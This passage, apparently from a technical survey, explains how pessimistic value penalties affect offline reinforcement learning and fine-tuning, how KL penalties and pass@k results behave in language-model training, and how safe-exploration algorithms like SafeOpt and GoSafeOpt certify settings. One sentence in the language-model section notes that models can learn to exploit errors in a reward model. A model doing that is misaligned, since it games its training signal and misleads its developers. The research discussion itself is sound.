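If heavy penalties cause the trouble, lighter ones might reduce it. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that gives each unseen action a value just below that of the best action in the data for the same situation. Suppose the recorded actions are worth 3 and 5, and an unseen one is worth 8. A heavily pessimistic method might score the unseen action at −20, whereas the mild method scores it at 4.99.

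This is meant to protect the value estimates for actions in the data. A neural network fits one smooth function to all actions, so sharply lowering its estimates for actions just outside the data also distorts its estimates for actions in the data. In practice, the method trains a second network to imitate the recorded choices, samples ten actions from it and uses the highest estimated value among them as the target for unseen actions. In its exact form, the method guarantees a policy at least as good as the one that produced the data.

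Lyu and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a set of benchmark datasets scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The method averaged 72.8 on 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, excluding the purely expert data, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 59.9. By late 2025 the leading method scored 83.6 on the same 12.

By design, the method still never selects the unseen action. A score of 4.99 excludes it just as −20 would, even though its true value is 8. The gain comes from making better use of recorded actions, so it isn't evidence that the method can select good unrecorded ones.

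Lyu and colleagues concluded that pessimism should be as mild as possible, but later work suggests that its pattern can matter more than its strength. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target from four positions spaced 90 degrees apart on a circle around it. They tested the arm from other positions on the circle, where the task is the same apart from the rotation. When the underestimates were the same in all four training positions, the arm's test score was 0.99 out of about 1, even with underestimates as large as 10. When the underestimates differed between positions, the score was 0.73 with underestimates of at most 0.1, and it fell as the underestimates grew.

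Penalties in offline learning can easily be uneven because they depend on which situations the data covers. If a robot arm is recorded in only one position, it will underrate equally good movements in another. Weltevrede and colleagues corrected this without new trials by training the policy to give the same output for rotated copies of each recorded situation. With poor-quality data from one position, the test score rose from 0.32 to 0.85. The method requires engineers to know in advance that rotation makes no difference, and the team tested it on only this task, with two learning algorithms.

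### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Staying close to the data can also help in ways that nobody designed. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their own negatives, which made success count as failure. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. On several datasets for this task, agents trained on wrong rewards hopped better than the policy that had produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

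The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. Recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so movements that lead to a fall soon lead to situations the data don't cover. A pessimistic learner that plans ahead gives these movements a low value, whatever the reward. The robot can stay within the data for a long time only by staying upright, and the longer recordings in these datasets also tended to score higher. Li and colleagues call the learner's tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

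The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. When all the recordings of a simulated running robot had the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than simple imitation. Results were also poor on datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, because an agent could stay within the data in many ways and only the reward could distinguish the good ones. A more varied dataset can therefore make a learner depend more on a correct reward, even though it improves the best policy available.

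This gives pessimism some value as a safety measure. Li and colleagues proved that if the data contain only safe situations and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will very probably stay within them too. On a safety benchmark, they deleted every recorded step that carried a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These performed about as well as the best specialised methods, though the agents still incurred substantial safety costs on the group of tasks that involved moving in circles.

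The same mechanism can exclude behaviour that developers want. Li and colleagues warn that if the data is biased against the user's intention, even the correct reward will not produce the right behaviour. For example, if operators had stopped every recording in which a robot moved fast, even when the speed was harmless, a pessimistic learner would avoid moving fast, however large the reward for it.

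The study also shows that benchmark scores are hard to interpret, because a method can score well without learning anything from the reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards, to check how much of its performance comes from the dataset's bias rather than the reward. High scores on datasets with a helpful bias are poor evidence about how much pessimism harms performance when the data leave out the best behaviour.

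### Learning without a penalty

A learner can also account for its uncertainty without penalising uncertain actions. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) show the effect of such a penalty using an example with two actions. The dataset covers only one of them, which succeeds 50% of the time. They trained a group of models on the data. The models' predictions agreed for the recorded action but varied widely for the other, so the uncertainty about the other was about ten times as high. Once the penalty for uncertainty was large enough, the learner always chose the recorded action, however good the other one was.

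The team trained a Bayesian agent without the penalty. This agent treats each model as a possible version of the world and maximises its average reward across them. Its policy depends on what has happened since deployment, so it can try the unknown action briefly and then settle on whichever action looks better. Suppose an agent has 100 turns and spends the first ten on the unknown action. If that action succeeds 90% of the time, the agent gets about 90 successes instead of the pessimist's 50. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent gets about 46. Like the retries described earlier, this approach is worthwhile only when failures do little harm.

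On realistic tasks, the Bayesian method's results varied with the quality and coverage of the data. Across 33 benchmark datasets, it was among the best on 5 of 11 with low-quality data, 5 of 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage. Its average score was close to that of the leading pessimistic method on the 12 walking and running datasets (80.1 against 83.6), but far lower on a set of maze tasks (28.8 against 64.9).

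Ni and colleagues then tested pessimism more directly by adding penalties of different strengths to their own method while keeping everything else the same. Across the 12 walking and running datasets, a weak penalty barely changed the average score, and the strongest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties clearly hurt performance on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, which contain little good behaviour. But on one medium-quality dataset for the hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

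A developer would therefore want to choose the strength of the penalty for each task. In benchmark studies, researchers usually choose settings by running candidate policies in the real task and keeping what works best, as Ni and colleagues did. Buckman and colleagues had already objected that this brings back the interaction that offline learning is supposed to avoid. A developer who has only the dataset cannot run that test and may not find out that the penalty is too strong.

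*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the dominance of pessimism to the standard formulation, which treats the policy learned from the data as final at deployment and does not aim to correct its errors through later experience. If training continues after deployment, new results could revise an untried action's initial low score.

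## Whether further experience removes the pessimism

Engineers often take a policy learned from fixed data, let it act in the real task and continue training it on the results, which is called offline-to-online training. The agent can now try actions that the dataset left out, but at first its value estimates for them are too low, and its policy seldom takes them because it was shaped by those estimates or by the recorded behaviour.

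### How long a low estimate lasts

In the earlier example, the recorded actions are worth 3 and 5 and an unseen action is worth 8. Suppose each try of the unseen action moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards 8. If heavy pessimism has set the estimate at −20, the agent needs 22 tries before it rates the action above 5. If mild pessimism has set it at 4.99, one try is enough. The strength of the penalty therefore greatly affects how many tries the agent needs once it can act, although it made no difference to the agent's choice while the data were fixed.

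The agent also has to make those tries. If it picks one of 100 actions at random in every tenth decision, it tries this action about once in 1,000 decisions, so 22 tries take about 22,000 decisions.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, looked for such lasting underestimates in a simulated running robot. They trained it on fixed data with Cal-QL, a pessimistic method designed to stop values from falling too low, and the resulting policy scored 48 on the D4RL scale described earlier. They then fine-tuned this policy with four different sets of value estimates, one from Cal-QL and three from agents that had learned by acting and reached scores of 12, 42 and 52.

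The latter three sets of estimates all led to faster improvement and a higher final score than Cal-QL's own. Even those from the agent that scored 12 did so, after an initial drop. After 500,000 further steps, Cal-QL's estimates were still too low for actions outside the original data. This detailed comparison covers only one dataset, but it shows that the pessimism can persist through a long period of further training.

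### Why removing the penalty at once can fail

Performance often collapses if the agent switches to an ordinary learner, with no penalty, as soon as it starts acting. Pessimistic training lowers estimates only in situations the dataset contains. In other situations the estimates are arbitrary, and some are far too high.

Wang, White and White (2025) explain the collapse with a small example in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*. The numbers below are added for illustration. Suppose the best first action is worth 10. The agent rates a second action at 0, but that action leads to an unrecorded situation. The agent estimates the situation's value at 50, although it is worth only 1. The agent tries the second action once by chance. If each update moves an estimate halfway to the new evidence, the action's rating jumps to 25 and the agent starts to prefer it. The rating takes four more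 poor episodes to fall below 10.

The agent corrects this error, but only after real failures. To measure how large these failures can be, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pessimistic policies in three simulated robot tasks with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used learner without a pessimistic penalty. In two of the tasks, every agent fell to nearly random performance before recovering. Learners that kept their offline caution mostly avoided the fall but improved slowly. A hospital could not accept such a fall in performance from its heating controller, even if the controller later saved energy.

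### Rebuilding the value estimates

One response is to discard the inherited value estimates and learn new ones before changing the policy. Xiao, Liu and colleagues keep the policy fixed for a preset number of steps while it acts, with occasional random actions, and learn the new values from the results. Without this warm-up, their method failed completely on the hardest tasks.

The method does not check whether the random actions are safe, and weak starting policies still got worse at first. Training the policy to also imitate its own past actions could prevent this early decline, but it sometimes lowered final performance.

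Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, rebuild the estimates before the agent acts. They first use the dataset to estimate what the offline policy would earn, this time without a penalty. The new estimates are higher, but they may favour actions that the policy has good reason to avoid. For SAC, the second step therefore limits each estimate to

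Q′(s, a) = min { Q(s, a), Q(s, â) − α ln [π(â|s) / π(a|s)] }

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the offline policy takes action a in situation s, â is its most likely action, and α sets the strength of the limit. Suppose â has a value of 10 and a probability of 0.8, and α is 0.5. An action with a probability of 0.01 and an estimate of 14 then gets a value of about 7.8. That is low enough to prevent a sudden switch but high enough for a few good results to change the ranking. If the action's probability were one in a billion, its value would be about −0.25, which would leave much of the original exclusion in place.

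The third step penalises the policy for moving too far from the best policy found so far. When an evaluation finds a better policy, it becomes the new reference, so the agent can move further from where it started. Luo and colleagues prove that, with suitable learning rates, the penalty eventually disappears and the agent reaches the best unconstrained policy. The proof does not bound failures during training.

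When Luo and colleagues left out the second step, performance fell sharply and did not recover. But the full method did not always beat simpler ones. On one maze task, its three versions scored 52, 80 and 86, while Cal-QL scored 71.

### Adjusting the level of caution

An agent can learn values for many levels of pessimism and choose between them as it acts, instead of fixing one level before deployment. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) defines Q(s, a, δ) as the largest number that the true value reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller δ gives a more cautious estimate.

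In the simplest version, the margin for uncertainty is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of trials. In the earlier example, one action averaged 0.5 over 10,000 trials and another averaged 0.9 over four. If the margin equals this expression, subtracting it from the averages gives scores of 0.48 and 0.03 at δ = 0.05, so the agent picks the familiar action. At δ = 0.6, the scores are 0.49 and 0.54, so it picks the other.

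During deployment, the agent gives more weight to the values of δ that best predict the results it sees, then draws δ at random according to those weights. This works best when the agent's ordinary experience shows that it has been too cautious. In the two-action example, trying the familiar action provides almost no evidence about the right δ, because that action's score hardly depends on δ. The agent would try the other action only if it drew a high δ.

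Hong and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with walls and lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time during training but only 15% of the time in the test, which made a short route past the lava worth taking. A standard pessimistic learner with a strong penalty kept to the long route. The new method became less pessimistic over ten attempts and took the short route. Falling into the lava only ended the chance of a reward in that attempt, so the agent could make mistakes and learn from them.

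They also tested it on 17 Atari games, using three datasets that differed in size and quality. Adjusting δ during play, rather than fixing it in advance, raised the typical score from 56.2 to 59.1 on one dataset and from 105.9 to 110.1 on another, but these differences are small enough to be chance. On the third, which came from an early stage of another agent's training, the score rose from 64.7 to 77.8.

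For problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table, Hong and colleagues prove that the estimates are true lower bounds with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent becomes less cautious as δ increases, but the guarantee also becomes weaker. At δ = 0.6, the bounds are only guaranteed to hold with probability at least 40%. The proof does not cover the neural networks used for Atari.

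A variant for further training also learns upper bounds. The agent picks the action with the highest upper bound among those whose lower bound is at least a chosen fraction of the best lower bound. In Asterix, this variant improved from 25.9 to 159.5, while a standard pessimistic learner improved from 18.6 to 52.7. But the filter can also cause lasting exclusion. If the fraction is one half and δ stays at 0.05, the filter excludes the action with four trials because its lower bound is only 0.03.

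### Training a policy to change its mind

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that an offline policy should be trained to use information it gains after deployment. For example, an agent is in a room with four doors, one of them unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the agent cannot always interpret it. If the agent gives the doors a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being unlocked, a fixed policy that picks the most likely door gets out 40% of the time. The rest of the time, it tries the same locked door forever, because nothing in the room changes. An adaptive policy moves on to the next door after each failure and gets out within four tries.

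Like the Bayesian agent of Ni and colleagues, the adaptive agent aims for the highest average reward across the environments that fit the data, and uses what it has seen since deployment. Ghosh and colleagues prove that even the best fixed policy can perform far worse than the best adaptive one.

The algorithm trains a group of value functions, each representing a possible environment. These start with equal weights, and during an episode the agent shifts weight towards those whose predictions match the results. Because the policy was trained on many different weightings, it can change its behaviour without further training.

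Adapting helped more when the agent had more left to discover. After training on 1,000 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 79% of new ones and a pessimistic agent 75%. After training on only 200, the figures were 31% and 23%. On standard robot benchmarks the gains were small, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to data that rarely left several plausible strategies open. In their navigation example, an agent whose data include a few trips along a side street can try the street and turn back if it is blocked. If the data include no such trips, adapting should be no better than taking the main road.

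The method has no safety guarantee. It maximises an average, which can favour an action with a small chance of disaster. A wrong door does not harm the agent that tries it.

### Letting performance decide

Automatic Jump Start, a method from Wang and colleagues, relaxes caution only when the agent appears to be doing well. A cautious policy controls the first part of each episode and an exploring policy controls the rest. At first, the exploring policy controls only the last step, where a mistake has little time to cause further losses. As training continues, the method estimates how well the combined policy would perform and gives the exploring policy more steps when the estimate improves.

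The method was tested on three simulated robots with three datasets each, with 15 runs for each of the nine combinations and no tuning for individual tasks. On average, its worst result was only slightly further below the starting policy than the worst result of a learner that stayed cautious throughout. By the end, it had improved about as much as SAC, without SAC's severe drop.

When the running robot started from a nearly optimal policy, the exploring policy never controlled more than about 100 of the 1,000 steps in the runs that Wang and colleagues show. The exploring policy took over faster when the starting policy was mediocre. This caution is reasonable, but a better way to begin the episode could remain untested unless the cautious policy found it. The performance estimate can also be wrong, so the method reduces the risk of a collapse but doesn't eliminate it.

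The same level of caution may also suit one task but not another. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares optimistic and pessimistic policies trained on four robot datasets. After 100,000 steps of further training on the original task, the pessimistic policies averaged 86.2 and the optimistic ones 57.2. When the researchers changed the gravity, friction, noise and rewards, the order reversed in all four cases, with the pessimistic policies averaging 33.8 and the optimistic ones 68.2.

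The proposed method, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies that balance predicted reward against uncertainty in different ways. It runs each policy once in the new task and keeps the best five. At every later step, it predicts each policy's reward in the current situation, adds a bonus for policies it has seldom used in similar situations, and picks the policy with the highest total. Only the chosen policy learns from the result.

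Across 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones, while Cal-QL averaged 65.7 and 44.3. A version of HiP3 with only one policy averaged 64.0 on the changed tasks, which suggests that keeping several policies accounts for much of the gain. An agent that started with no earlier data also beat Cal-QL, averaging 71.9 on the original tasks and 59.4 on the changed ones, which shows that starting from a pessimistic policy is not always an advantage. However, this agent practised in a learned simulation of the task, which Cal-QL does not do, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pessimism.

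These results depend on trials that may be unsafe. The initial selection runs up to 100 policies for as many as 500 steps each, so it can add 50,000 steps to the 100,000 that the study counts. Choosing the five policies from estimates avoids these trials, and doing so only lowered the average on four changed tasks from 82.1 to 78.4. Performance also dropped early in further training. In 24 runs, the median time to recover was 12,000 steps and the longest was 38,000. The researchers suggest keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period, or delaying large updates.

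### Keeping a language model near its starting point

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, by raising the probability of answers that earn a high reward. The reward often comes from another model that predicts human preferences, and the language model can learn to exploit its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, so that training maximises

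average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) over the answers y that the trained model gives, where π and π_ref are the probabilities of an answer under the trained and reference models. β controls the strength of the KL penalty. The reference is most often the model after it has learned to follow instructions, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If the reference model stays fixed, the KL penalty resembles the proximal penalty in offline learning, which does not shrink as evidence accumulates.

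The best possible result under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. With β = 0.05, its probability rises to 99.8%. With β = 0.1 it reaches only about 2%, and with β = 0.5 about seven in a million.

Even with a weak penalty, training can reward an answer only if the model produces it. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem in each of 20 rounds, the chance that a one-in-a-million answer appears is about 0.016%. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) points out that if all eight attempts fail, the model learns almost nothing from them under a common training method, because that method scores each attempt relative to the others.

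There is little direct evidence about the penalty. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reports that relaxing it at certain critical points in an answer improved exploration, but the experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, on simple arithmetic. Most of the debate concerns reinforcement learning in general, with or without the penalty.

### Whether training finds what the base model almost never does

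Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is about 99%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one test with 128 attempts, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to especially hard problems in one mathematics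 set. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 with at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that training made existing solutions more likely but did not produce fundamentally new ones.

One explanation for the losses, from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), is that training can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one appears in any sample. This is another form of the hot stove effect, because training rules out the correct approach before it has ever succeeded.

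Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can learn to solve new problems even while the total number it can solve falls. They trained a mathematics model for 20 passes through its problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the team trained only on problems with no success in the latest eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

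Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can never solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so some apparent discoveries may be solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. Selection can also exaggerate gains. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems picked because one method had solved them within 16 attempts and the base and trained models had not. That method's success rate on them was 9.4% in the original attempts but 3.6% over 256 attempts.

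Training may still reach answers that the base model almost never gives. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems that use the same steps raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 35% of the time, even if training never sampled the full solution.

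Help from a teacher can also make up for the lack of successful samples. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* reports training a model on 128 problems it could not solve by itself, using a teacher's solutions to guide it to the answers. This matched or beat ordinary training on 2,000 problems, and on a hard mathematics test it improved pass@k at every k up to 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 from a similar use of teachers across three families of models. These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who also found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one.

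## Safe exploration that cannot leave its starting region

The training methods described so far correct low estimates by letting the agent try actions that may fail, so they are unsuitable for a machine that a single failure could destroy. Safe exploration aims to learn by acting while keeping the chance of any failure very small. The learner starts from options already known to be safe and works outwards. SafeOpt, the algorithm that never left the pendulum's first patch of settings, is the standard example, and its mathematics shows which options it can never reach.

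### How SafeOpt certifies a setting

SafeOpt needs at least one starting setting that is known to be safe, even if it performs badly. Every setting a has an unknown performance f(a) and an unknown safety margin g(a). A setting is safe if its margin is zero or more. For the pendulum, the margin was its smallest distance from the 90-degree limits during a trial.

After each trial, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each setting's margin as μ with uncertainty σ. The uncertainty grows with distance from the settings already tried. The lower bound on a setting's margin is l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a), and the upper bound is μ(a) + βσ(a), where β controls how cautious the bounds are. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a certified setting stays certified.

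To certify untried settings, SafeOpt uses the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between two settings. If a′ is already certified, SafeOpt also certifies a when

l(a′) − L |a − a′| ≥ 0

Suppose a′ has a margin of at least 0.6 and L is 2. Even if the margin falls as fast as L allows, it stays non-negative up to a distance of 0.3 from a′, so SafeOpt certifies every setting within that distance. All the settings that have passed this test so far form the certified safe set.

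SafeOpt then chooses its next trial from two groups within that set. Maximisers are settings that could still be the best. If one setting's performance lies between 4 and 6 and another's between 1 and 3.5, the second is not a maximiser, because its upper bound is below 4. Expanders are settings where a good result would certify at least one new neighbour. SafeOpt tries the maximiser or expander with the greatest uncertainty. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* explains that early trials are nearly all at the edge of the certified set, where uncertainty is usually highest, and that the algorithm later alternates between expanding the set and improving performance within it.

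### Two safe intervals with a gap between them

The reachable safe set contains every option that a learner could ever certify in this way. If the learner can measure margins to within an error of ε, one round of certification extends a set S to

R(S) = S ∪ { a : g(a′) − ε − L |a − a′| ≥ 0 for some a′ in S }

Repeating this step from the starting set until it adds no new settings gives the reachable safe set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* proves that, with a chosen high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting whose performance is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set. The guarantee does not cover safe settings outside that set.

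For example, suppose a machine has one setting that runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1. The safety margin rises linearly from 0 at setting 0 to 1 at setting 1, then changes linearly to −0.5 at 2.5, 1 at 4 and 0 at 5. The settings from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5 are therefore safe, and those in between are not. The margin changes by 1 per unit of distance, so the correct L is 1. The best performance is 6 in the first safe interval and 9 in the second.

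The learner starts at setting 1 with a measurement error of 0.05. The margin there is 1, so the learner can certify every setting within 0.95, from 0.1 to 1.9. At 1.9 the margin is only 0.1. Subtracting the error leaves 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 step to the next setting. To certify setting 3, the learner would need a certified setting whose margin is at least as large as its distance from 3. Setting 1 has a margin of 1 but is 2 away, and setting 1.9 has a margin of 0.1 but is 1.1 away. The learner therefore ends up with a performance of 6.

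More trials or better sensors would not help. Let u be any unsafe setting between a certified setting a′ and a setting a beyond the gap. The margin is below zero at u and cannot change faster than L, so the margin at a′ must be less than L |u − a′|. Since a is further from a′ than u is, the margin at a′ is also less than L |a − a′|, and the test fails. This holds for any correct L and a gap of any width. It also holds with several settings, as long as every combination in the range is a possible choice, because a straight line between two separate safe regions must pass through an unsafe point.

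*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) states as a formal result that SafeOpt can discover the best safe setting only if that setting was already reachable at the start, regardless of what SafeOpt learns in later trials.

### What a wrong Lipschitz constant costs

Engineers rarely know L exactly. If they set it too low, at 0.5 in the example, the learner certifies everything up to 2.9 in its first step, including nine unsafe settings. They therefore have reason to set it too high, but the learner then covers less of even the first interval, because expansion stops wherever the margin, minus the error of 0.05, is smaller than L times the step of 0.1.

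| Assumed L | Expansion stops where the margin is below | Certified settings | Share of the 21 safe settings in the first interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.15 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 19 |
| 3 (overstated) | 0.35 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 15 |

If the best setting in the first interval is 1.8, a learner that assumes L is 3 will never try it. A finer grid recovers most of the loss, because the same learner with steps of 0.01 stops only where the margin is below 0.08. But it moves outwards in shorter steps, so it needs more trials.

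Many robotics applications leave out L and certify a setting whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound there meets the safety threshold. The proof above does not cover this version, but it too usually cannot certify settings far from any data. There, the model returns to its initial assumptions, typically an estimate of 0 with an uncertainty of 1. With β = 2, the lower bound is then −2, which is below a threshold of 0.

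*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses this to calculate a limit on how far from its data such a learner can certify safety. In the paper's example, the limit with ten observations is about 0.56, so the learner cannot reach a second safe region more than 0.7 away. The limit rises slowly with more data, to about 0.72 for a hundred observations. These figures are upper limits, and the learner's actual reach in the example was shorter.

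### When the learner has to travel

An engineer tuning a controller can try any setting next, but a rover has to drive to each new place and may be unable to get back. Moldovan and Abbeel address this with a return requirement. They imagine an operator who may recall the agent at any moment, and they call a policy safe at a level of 80% if the agent has at least an 80% chance of getting home whenever the recall comes.

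Safety in this sense depends on the whole policy, so it cannot be reduced to a list of permitted places. Suppose a rover has a 5% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses a patch of sand. The probability that it is still free is 0.95⁴, or 81%, after four crossings and 77% after five. The same crossing can therefore be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on how often the policy repeats it. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is intractable in general (NP-hard), so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition.

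This condition replaces uncertain probabilities with their averages and then subtracts a correction for the uncertainty. Suppose a path leads either home or into a ditch, and the probability that it leads home is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The true chance of getting home is then 0.7. The correction adds up, for each outcome, the average amount by which its probability may fall below its mean. That amount is 0.1 for getting home and 0.1 for the ditch, so the method subtracts 0.2 and counts the chance as 0.5. If the required level is 0.6, the method rejects a path that meets it. Evidence from similar paths could shrink the correction, but if the agent can learn about this path only by taking it, the path stays excluded.

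Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, made the problem easier by assuming that the agent knows where each move leads and is unsure only about which places are safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a new place when it passes three tests:

- Its safety margin is high enough, judged from nearby places as in SafeOpt.
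- The agent can get there in one move from a place it has already added.
- The agent can get back to those places by a route on which every stop passes the first test.

The algorithm repeats this as the agent gathers data. With high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe place or gets stuck, and it explores everything that any learner could certify under these rules, up to the measurement error. Turchetta and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on digital terrain maps with a simulated rover.

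The extra tests exclude more than SafeOpt does. A flat crater floor with dangerously steep walls is out of reach even if orbital images prove that the floor is safe. A ledge that the rover can drop onto but not climb back from fails the third test. This exclusion is temporary if the rover later certifies another way out. If there is no other way out, the rule forbids the ledge permanently, even on the last day of a mission, when the rover no longer needs a way back.

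### Interrupting a trial

SafeOpt treats each trial as a single success or failure, but a controller takes time to drop a pole, and a computer can step in before it does. GoSafe, the method that reached the pendulum's second patch, does this with a backup policy. After SafeOpt's 20 trials, Baumann and colleagues used 100 more to learn which positions and speeds the already certified controllers could recover from. GoSafe then tried uncertified settings, and the backup policy took over when the pendulum came near the edge of those recoverable states. Most of these trials ended early, and the pole never dropped in several complete runs of the method.

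An interruption does not prove that the new controller would have failed, because it cuts off the part of the trial that would have shown whether the controller was safe. This is a new form of one-sided feedback. The best controller might swing the arm widely for a moment and then settle, and GoSafe would stop it at the same point each time. GoSafe is therefore guaranteed to find the best setting only if that setting never takes the machine to the edge of the recoverable states. GoSafe keeps a list of interrupted settings and can try them again if it later learns to recover from more states.

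GoSafe has to search a grid of possible states, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. Sukhija and colleagues avoid the search in GoSafeOpt. If a controller completes a trial safely, it must also be safe from every state it passed through, so each safe trial adds many states to a list of places where a backup is available. A new controller may continue only while some state on the list satisfies

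l ≥ Lₓ (d + Ξ)

Here l is the certified margin of the backup policy for that state, d is the distance between that state and the machine's current state, and Ξ is the furthest the machine can move before the next measurement. Lₓ is the most the margin can change per unit of distance between states. With a margin of 0.2, an Lₓ of 2 and a Ξ of 0.02, the trial may continue while the machine is within 0.08 of the listed state. If engineers overstate Lₓ as 4, the distance shrinks to 0.03 and the method interrupts more trials that would have been safe.

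The method also assumes that harm depends on the worst moment of a trial, such as the closest approach to a wall. A backup policy can stop an arm from getting any closer, but it cannot undo harm that adds up over time, such as wear.

Sukhija and colleagues ran each method 20 times for 200 trials on a simulated robot arm with a known second safe region. SafeOpt barely improved on its starting policy, which was already close to the best in its region. GoSafeOpt found the second region and came within 0.007 of the best score from an exhaustive search. About 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The few failures happened while GoSafeOpt was expanding a certified region as SafeOpt does, so the backup policies did not cause them.

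The team then tuned a real Franka arm that had to follow a path near a wall. They adjusted its stiffness in three directions, from 0 to 1.2 times the manufacturer's values, starting at 0.6. In three runs of 50 trials, GoSafeOpt had no failures and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger problems. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real arm had separate safe regions, so this result is weaker evidence that GoSafeOpt can cross a gap between them than the simulation and pendulum results. GoSafeOpt chose the highest stiffness allowed in two directions, 1.2 times the manufacturer's values, so a better setting may have been outside the permitted range.

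### Borrowing evidence from a related task

If nobody can interrupt a trial, the evidence about the far side of the gap has to come from another source, such as an earlier version of the machine or a simulator. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* fits one Gaussian process to data from both the earlier task and the new one, so that the earlier results can raise the lower bounds for the new task. In its experiments, this let the learner explore several separate safe regions and reduced the number of trials it needed.

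How much the old data helps depends on how closely the tasks are related. Suppose the safety margins in both tasks have a prior estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, and the old machine's margin at a distant setting was 1.5. If the correlation between the tasks is ρ, the new machine's estimated margin is 1.5ρ and its uncertainty is √(1 − ρ²). With β = 2, the lower bound is 0 at a correlation of 0.8. At 0.9 it is about 0.48, so the learner can certify the setting, but at 0.7 it is about −0.38 and the setting stays excluded.

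The learner can check the correlation only where it has data from both machines, which at first means the starting region. If a design change affected only the distant settings, the model would overestimate their safety and the first trial there could fail. Transfer therefore lets the learner cross the gap by assuming that the machines are as similar on the far side as they are in the starting region.

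### Starting from a safe policy

A third approach starts with a complete policy that is safe but performs poorly, and hands control back to it whenever exploring becomes too risky. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call their version SOOPER in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. This prior policy can come from a simulator or from pessimistic training on fixed data.

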